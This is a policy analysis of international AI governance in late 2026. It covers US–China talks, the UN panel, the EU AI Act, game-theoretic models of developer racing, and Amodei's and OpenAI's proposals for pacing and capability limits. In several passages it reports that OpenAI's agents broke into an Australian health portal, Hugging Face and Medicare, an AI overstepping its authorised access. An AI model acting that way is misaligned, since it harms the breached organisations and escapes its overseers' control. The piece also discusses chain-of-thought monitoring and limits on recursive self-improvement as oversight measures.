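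The strongest objection is to the treaty's limits on research. A cap on compute would gradually stop working as training becomes three times more efficient each year, so Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that improves training efficiency or otherwise leads towards superintelligence. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Governments do restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, but the research this treaty would ban is much closer to ordinary computer science, where a faster way to multiply matrices, for example, helps both weather forecasters and AI developers.

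Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions narrow and exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They are right that the cap would fail without such restrictions. But governments would have to police ideas for decades, including in countries where researchers have few protections against the state. They reply that a private company with a superintelligence would threaten freedom more than the treaty would. That may be correct if superintelligence is close and nothing milder could prevent it, and much of the disagreement about the treaty is about those two conditions.

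## What governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, governments had agreed to talk, study the risks together, test some models jointly and protect their chip supplies. The European Union had also passed a law that applies to foreign companies. No government had agreed to cap its developers' compute or to let international inspectors into their data centres.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | What they promise | Who checks | Where companies sit |
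|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | To discuss AI's risks and benefits and warn each other of incidents | Nobody | Outside, although the governments may depend on them for news of incidents |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; every UN member in the Dialogue | A yearly report and a yearly discussion | Nobody | They can speak at the Dialogue but have no vote |
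| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | To share testing methods and run joint tests | Nobody | They supply models if they choose to |
| Pax Silica declaration | The United States and nine partners | To protect AI supply chains and stop theft and smuggling | Each government at home | They must follow whatever export rules result |
| Planned G20 compact | The G20's members, if they agree | Nothing yet | Undecided | Undecided |
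| EU AI Act | 27 member states | Legal duties for anyone who sells models in the EU | The European Commission | They are subjects of the law |

Only the EU's arrangement includes an authority that can punish a developer.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials met in September, during trade negotiations just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges in general terms, as candid and constructive.

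After the state visit of 23 to 25 September, the United States and China both announced, in separate accounts, that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list of results, printed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" as the seventh of eight items.

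The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, according to NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*. This difference is harmless while the two governments are only talking, but they would need a shared definition before writing a rule.

Xi told Trump that their countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. This sounds like a complaint about American limits on chip exports. Foreign Minister Wang Yi put more weight on preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, in remarks published in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

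Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

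#### Does the channel work yet?

The emergency channel was not yet operational in the week of the Shenzhen summit in November, and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, sources told Reuters (VOA, 2026). Neither Bessent nor the Chinese government is reported to have announced the channel's opening after the summit.

The rules for using the channel are also unclear. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would justify an alert or what it would contain. On 17 November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may have settled some of this privately, but companies also need to know the threshold to report incidents in time.

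Some observers compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a government may not know what a private company's AI agents are doing, while Washington and Moscow each knew where their own missiles were.

If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese health portal in June 2026 instead of the Australian one, and the timing had been the same, OpenAI would have taken up to 54 days to notice and another 29 to tell anyone. The American government would have had nothing to report over the hotline for up to 83 days. If Chinese investigators had found the intrusion first, they might well have taken it for an American intelligence operation. A working hotline therefore depends on each country requiring its own developers to report such incidents quickly.

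It would still be worth having because a prompt message that an attack was accidental could prevent retaliation, particularly if the sender included technical evidence the other side could check. China would have good reason to doubt a denial without evidence.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

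The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and doesn't mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding.

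Bessent's account is plausible because it fits what Xi said and the two countries have agreed on something similar before. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower, but it appeared in an official statement, whereas the public evidence for the new one is Bessent's description in a television interview.

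Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. The first half covers "any" military decision and the second only "major" actions, so a small drone strike might need a human under one half but not the other. "Involved" could mean that an officer weighs the evidence and chooses a target, or has ten seconds to approve a target the machine has chosen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on machine recommendations.

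Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if they did, compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon looks the same from outside whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. Each side would have to show the other how its command systems work, which armed forces are extremely reluctant to do.

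Both countries are putting more AI into their forces. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article, that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command does not necessarily break the understanding, since "major military actions" may exclude most of what it does. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly would help preserve human judgement in the American forces, but Congress has not passed them.

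### Trump's position on global regulation

At the same summit, Trump told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He added that his country would not allow it, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control of AI.

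But Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said they "didn't get into the definition". Frudd reported that he later told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

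These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to who makes the rules. He could then accept bilateral talks with Xi in place of global regulation, because a deal between them would give other countries no vote and he could walk away from it. A UN agency would have its own staff and procedures, and its members might outvote him. But he has also resisted binding rules at home, where other countries have no vote, so his concern about the cost to American companies is probably just as important.

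Bessent also argued that the United States should keep competing because any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", as he told CNBC. This claim is false for 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare. It is also worrying because Bessent is in charge of the incident channel, which will work only if each government accepts that its own companies can cause incidents.

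The rivalry over chips continued. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough followed, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that an easy deal could build trust. He may be right, but neither side would learn how to test AI models from a farm deal.

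### The G20 in Miami and the British plan

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its next summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort near Miami, so as of early December it has produced no result on AI. Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting there.

The agenda gives little reason to expect a global agreement. Its main themes are energy security, new technologies and cutting regulation, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026). The United States has not invited South Africa, which is a G20 member, or the heads of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) links the two institutions' absence to an American effort to narrow the G20's agenda. In July, sources had already described the summit as a backdrop for the Trump–Xi meeting,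 according to Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026).

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to seek a compact on AI at a summit that year. The G20 is a useful forum for this because it includes the United States, China, the EU and large developing countries such as India and Brazil, and is small enough for leaders to negotiate directly.

However, the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. Trump will still be in office, and he could block the compact or accept one too vague to matter. Britain would do better to seek a few precise promises, such as a deadline for reporting serious incidents, than a long statement of principles. It would also have to decide whether developers may help write a text that only governments will sign.

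### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and do not represent their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and members must declare conflicts of interest. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

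The panel's main task is to summarize existing research in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do. It covers only civilian AI, so it cannot assess the military systems that Trump and Xi discussed. It also has no power to demand evidence from developers.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where all UN members can discuss AI with one another and with companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Assembly scheduled the first two for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel presents its report at the Dialogue, so its members had less than five months from their appointment to prepare the first one. The chairs then summarize the discussion, but governments do not have to accept the summary or act on it.

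The American government objected in February that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. The objection seems overstated, because the panel can only write reports and does not govern anything. It still has some basis, because agreed science can lead to rules. The climate panel's reports helped create pressure for climate treaties, so a government that wants no treaty on AI has some reason to oppose the AI panel.

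The panel's best feature is its breadth. Most countries have no AI institute of their own, and the other expert reports available to them come largely from rich countries or AI developers. China and most American allies voted for the panel, so countries that would distrust an American or Chinese report may take its findings seriously.

### The network of government AI institutes

Governments with technical staff also work together in a smaller group. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China did not join. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator.

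The network's members promise to share methods and test models together. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1, partly to see how much small differences in method changed the results. A later exercise tested agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. This work is useful because governments can't compare their findings about a model if they measure it differently.

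Anyone can download Llama, so the institutes did not need Meta's permission to test it. Testing an unreleased model generally requires the company's cooperation, which network membership does not entitle them to. The network cannot stop a release, and its members do not have to act on one another's results. Its technical work could later support an international standard, but China would have had no part in developing it. Bessent's planned exchange of testing practice with China might partly make up for this if the officials involved include people who run the tests.

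### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chains for AI. It began in December 2025. On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that ten members had signed the "San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity". The signatories are the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

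The signatories promise to respond jointly to economic coercion and supply disruptions, and to prevent the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that might endanger national security, according to VOA. They also plan to protect the ports, power supplies, communications and computer networks on which the industry depends. None of this limits what an AI developer may build. The declaration is mostly good for developers in the signatory countries, because the signatories promise to protect private investment and make the supply of chips more secure.

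The ten signatories do not include Taiwan, home of TSMC, or the Netherlands, home of ASML. Both governments may cooperate in other ways, but the signatories do not control the whole supply chain by themselves.

The State Department has said the initiative does not aim to isolate any country. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the declaration by opposing what VOA paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. The objection serves China's interests, but China also has reason to see itself as the target, because the United States announced chip restrictions the following day.

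Pax Silica could help or hinder a later agreement to limit AI. Governments that work together to trace smuggled chips would learn some of the skills they need for a chip registry. But such a registry would work only if China revealed where its chips are, and China is less likely to do so if the countries asking are also trying to cut off its supply.

### What the EU can demand of foreign developers

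The EU has gone further than any of these groups, without asking other countries to join. Its AI Act requires developers based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU if they offer a general-purpose model there. The representative must keep technical documents and answer the authorities.

If a developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents.

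Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in several ways:

- It can demand documents and information from the developer.
- If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access for this purpose, including to source code.
- It can order the developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk.
- It can restrict a model's availability, or have the developer withdraw or recall it from the European market.

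The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses to hand over information or give access. These powers are much stronger than METR's at Anthropic, because the developer can't choose the evaluator or end the arrangement. The code of practice makes compliance easier to judge but does not limit these powers.

The Commission still has to be willing to use its enforcement powers. Demanding the source code of a leading American model could start a dispute with the US government, and Trump threatened in 2025 to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission also has to hire people who can understand what developers give them. Its early requests will probably matter more than its early fines, since a developer that successfully resists a request would encourage other developers to do the same.

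The Act also has gaps. It excludes military and national security uses, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. An internal OpenAI model carried out the Medicare break-in, and the Commission might have had trouble applying the Act to a similar break-in at a European agency. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with some models in 2024. The Act doesn't cover a model withheld this way, even if it can attack Europeans over the internet.

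### Who is left out

In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. The count is now out of date, but Pax Silica and the US–China talks have not helped those countries.

Excluded countries complain that others write rules they will have to follow. For this reason, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called in July 2025 for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Excluded countries also complain that they lack the chips, data and trained people to benefit from AI. A seat at the UN helps with the first complaint but does not provide these resources.

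China has tried to appeal to both concerns. It proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries may gain useful technology, but they could also come to depend on Chinese suppliers, much as Pax Silica's members may on American ones.

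Excluding countries from the talks is also a safety problem, because an AI agent can attack a country that has no frontier developer and no part in them. Australia's government was the first national government known to have suffered a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and an alert sent only between Washington and Beijing would not have reached it. Australia is at least a close American ally with a cyber security centre, whereas a poorer country might never learn that a break-in had happened.

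### Why they want different things

Each main participant favours the kind of agreement in which it has the most influence. The United States has the leading developers and Nvidia, so it has more to lose from shared limits than anyone else. It prefers voluntary commitments at home, supply agreements with allies and direct talks with its main rival.

China has strong AI developers but is behind in advanced chips. Direct talks with Washington give it recognition as an equal and a chance to argue against export controls. At the UN, it can count on support from many developing countries. It can also present itself there as the more cooperative power without giving up much, as long as the UN cannot impose anything on it.

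The EU has few frontier developers but hundreds of millions of fairly rich customers, so its best way to influence AI governance is through access to its market. Most UN members have neither frontier developers nor a large, rich market, and they want a forum where each country has one vote. Many of them also care less about a future superintelligence than about getting affordable AI, keeping control of their data, and protecting jobs.

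These are tendencies rather than fixed positions. India signed the Pax Silica declaration and also belongs to BRICS. Britain coordinates the institute network, has joined the American supply group and wants a compact that includes China. Even within the American administration, officials disagree about how tightly to restrict chips, although Bessent has played down the disagreement.

Incident reporting is probably the best candidate for a common rule. The EU already requires it from the largest developers, the United States and China have agreed in principle to warn each other, and countries without AI companies need warnings at least as much. It would also burden developers far less than a limit on training. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, how quickly developers must report it and which other countries to warn.

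## Agreeing to slow or limit development

Slowing down can hurt a developer more than the embarrassment of reporting an incident, because it can lose customers, staff and its place at the frontier. Several developers nonetheless said in 2026 that the whole industry should go slower. They call this pacing, meaning deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows without stopping development. Understanding why these companies race despite saying they would rather not helps in deciding what they should agree to.

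### Two toy games

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to go ahead or to wait and do more safety work. The payoffs below are made up, and each combines money, influence and safety into a single number.

| What the developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both go ahead | 2 each | 2 each |
| One goes ahead alone | 4 for the one that goes, 1 for the one that waits | 3 for the one that goes, 1 for the one that waits |

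In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the two developers would rather both wait than both race. But if its rival waits, a developer gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by waiting. Racing is better by 1 in either case, so both race. Promises don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

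A penalty helps if someone can detect cheating. A developer does better by waiting when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than 1, which is what it gains by going ahead. A penalty of 4 therefore needs a chance of detection above 25%, and a penalty of 2 needs one above 50%. A penalty below 1 is too small to make waiting the better choice, even if every cheater is caught.

In the *stag hunt*, waiting together is the best outcome for each developer, so one that trusted its rival would wait without any penalty. The trouble is doubt. If q is the probability that the rival waits, then:

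- waiting is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q
- going ahead is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Waiting is the better choice when q is above 50%. A developer that puts q at 40% expects 2.2 from waiting and 2.4 from going ahead, so it goes ahead, even though it would prefer that both wait.

Trust is harder when there are more rivals. If one defector would spoil the agreement, and each rival is independently 90% likely to wait, the chance that all of them wait is 59% with five rivals and 48% with seven.

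An agreement between developers needs enforcement if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but trustworthy information if they are in a stag hunt. OpenAI describes its position as something like a stag hunt. In its statement of 30 November, it complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to make the same complaint, because it sounds better and doesn't invite penalties.

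Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI had paused some of its work in September, and Anthropic was holding back its next training run. Google may have tested its models with great care, but its rivals' restraint evidently didn't persuade it to stop releasing them. It seems safer to design an agreement for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by cheating whatever the others do. If the developers are instead in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to comply as long as the others do, the penalties will do little harm because nobody will want to cheat.

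### From an employees' letter to a three-step plan

Amodei came to support slowing AI development during 2026. According to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, he still thought in January that a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. In June his company, Anthropic, suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. Scientific American reported that Anthropic thought a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

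In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei linked to it in September when he adopted the phrase. Employees can't bind their employers, so the letter is unenforceable, and someone with authority over the companies would still have to set the limits. The letter is most useful in a stag hunt, where a developer wants to know what its rivals really prefer, because a rival's engineers may be a better guide to that than its chief executive.

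Amodei's September plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets in embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also explained how developers could use the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compared trying to make them safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes that even a year or two of extra work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the value of pacing depend on what the companies do with the time,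 and a three-month delay would not improve safety if a developer's safety staff spent it helping to ship products.

Amodei's plan treats pacing mostly as a stag hunt among companies, in which each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. Evaluators would show each developer what the others were doing, but the plan does not penalize cheating. Only the first step binds Anthropic, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) fairly complains that a company can let others monitor its work without slowing down.

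For the third step, Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. He compared it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it was just at the edge of what is possible. A speed limit would be harder to verify than those agreements, because each superpower could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellite images cannot show how recent a model a laboratory is using to write its training code.

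### Five principles for a law

By the end of November Amodei wanted legislation. His second essay outlines a US law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

1. *Risk assessment.* Developers would assess a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
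2. *Testing and auditing.* Amodei's aviation-style tests would let the government block the training and internal use of a dangerous model, as well as its release.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Developers would have to admit them.
4. *A speed limit.* After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation.
5. *Pacing by capability.* The government could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without the safety and security measures required for that level.

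Under the second principle, testers would also try to steal model weights or trade secrets to check the developer's security, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is otherwise very hostile to the plan. Federal law would mostly set a minimum, and states could go further. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm if it had failed to take reasonable care, which would give developers a reason to do more than the regulator asks.

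The waiting period is the most original of the five. Amodei wants it to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it keeps the process from accelerating out of control. It also gives people time to study each model. A qualified agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

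The wait would protect against a sudden acceleration but do little to slow development at its present pace. If a model could design and train its successor instantly, a 60-day wait would limit the developer to about six generations a year, a 90-day wait to about four, and Anthropic's 14-day version to 26. A developer that takes six months over each generation would barely be affected, because it could keep using the previous model during the wait. The wait also doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last, so the fifth principle is needed to catch a single very large jump.

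A law would have to define "significantly more capable", or a developer could avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements. It would also have to define what counts as using one model to improve another. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training code is presumably breaking the rule. Asking it for a better way to monitor another model's reasoning is safety work, but the answer might also help to train a stronger model. Embedded evaluators could judge such cases if they could see what employees asked the model to do.

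These principles suit a prisoner's dilemma because an agency would enforce them. Its power to block a model would also work better than many fines, because a developer that can't use or release its model loses most of what it hoped to gain, while a fine makes going ahead more expensive.

But with enforcement, much of the risk comes from the enforcer instead. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined procedure, and courts could presumably review their decisions, although a court case might take longer than the delay itself.

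Mowshowitz worries more that the law would be too easy to satisfy. He argues that a developer could probably game its risk reports, and he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law while keeping its own policy alongside it. He also asks who would decide whether a report is good enough. Congress would still have to pass the law and Trump would have to sign it, and so far Trump has preferred voluntary accords.

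### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own call for limits on the same day as Amodei's essay. Its first principle was that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Its second principle was that developers should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards.

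OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be "monitorability", meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely heavily on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This gets harder as models become more capable.

The first principle goes further than Amodei's waiting period, which limits only how fast a developer may move. OpenAI proposes a limit on how capable AI may become, and wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. It also recognised the prisoner's dilemma when it said that shared standards should keep cautious companies from falling behind, but it named nobody to enforce them. It expects companies to set the standards together, admits that interpreting them will take judgement, and leaves "society" to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The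 proposal contains no numerical limits, so no company could yet break such an agreement.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI does have a measure in mind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen before:

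L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the test, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token after reading the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have an L of 0.

If a model gives the three tokens in a test probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is about 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, so the model is roughly as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

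Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and linked some of them to new abilities. The table's middle column converts each score into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
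| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet reached; he expects further transformative abilities but doesn't know which |

Perplexity scores change very little while models' abilities change enormously. Pachocki accepts that nobody could have said in advance which ability would appear at which score. A limit based on perplexity would therefore set the point at which developers stop and check what a model can do.

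He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as finding a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. He thinks this is urgent because AI could start producing many improvements to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring work would keep up. But he set neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out.

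Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a threshold because many of the gains in training efficiency that a compute cap misses should lower perplexity. Developers also watch perplexity fall during training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit.

Pachocki gives four caveats:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare.
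- Predicting tokens is not a task anyone cares about for its own sake.
- The measure misses progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning has greatly increased what models can do without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable.

It is hard to know how big a step is without knowing the floor, the lowest error possible. Cutting error from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small reductions in error near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so equally spaced limits might become less and less cautious.

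The most serious problem for a cap is that the score misses progress made after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of that progress.

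A binding limit might make this worse by pushing developers to work harder on whatever it didn't count. The first SALT agreement capped missile launchers but not warheads, and both superpowers then fitted missiles with several warheads each. Pachocki suggests using perplexity alongside other measurements, which any serious agreement would have to do.

### When one company owns the test

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of code from its internal codebase, which it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI has good commercial reasons not to publish that code, but unless it does, outsiders can't check the scores, and rivals' models can be tested on it only with OpenAI's permission.

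Microsoft got that permission. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company's access to the test was a special case. He reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because Microsoft uses the same test set and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

Scores per token can mislead when models use different tokenizers. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. Model A cuts it into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, where lower is better, for a total of 200. Model B cuts it into 200 longer tokens and scores 0.95, for a total of 190. A looks better per token, but B predicted the whole text better. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead, which divides the total by the length of the text in bytes and by the natural logarithm of 2. On that measure A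 scores 0.289 and B scores 0.274, so B comes out ahead. Comparisons across OpenAI's own history may have the same problem, because it changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this.

Even with a fair unit, code written by one company is a poor common test. A model trained on other code in OpenAI's style would probably score better on the test than an equally capable model from Google. Google could then build a stronger model than OpenAI could before reaching the limit. This bias seems unintended, since it would hurt OpenAI first, but Anthropic or a regulator could hardly accept a limit whose meaning depended on files that only OpenAI could inspect or replace.

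A cap would also give developers a reason to cheat by scoring worse on tests, when they normally want to score well. For example, a developer could leave some code out of its training data to score worse on OpenAI's test, while still improving its model at biology or persuasion.

A public body or an independent evaluator could deal with much of this by keeping several secret collections of text, in different languages and subjects, and running the tests itself. It would need access to base models, which companies guard closely, and it would have to replace any texts that leaked. Mowshowitz proposes that companies start by publishing their own scores, even if nobody can compare them across companies, since outsiders could still see from one company's trend whether its progress is speeding up. These scores would be useful in a stag hunt, but they would give an enforcer too little information.

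He also explains why Anthropic might not have published its scores by early December. It had just sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, during which a new technical disclosure might have exposed it to lawsuits from investors. Microsoft, also a listed company, did publish its scores, but it was not in the middle of a share sale.

### Competitors who agree to slow down

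A company may decide on its own to train more slowly, but an agreement with its competitors to do so looks a lot like a cartel, because the companies are jointly limiting what they produce. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a plain deal between rivals to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Companies risk large fines, executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

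Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that judges may not excuse an agreement because competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI developers who defended an agreement to slow development by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument. Courts would probably be more lenient about a shared testing method than about a promise not to train models above a certain size.

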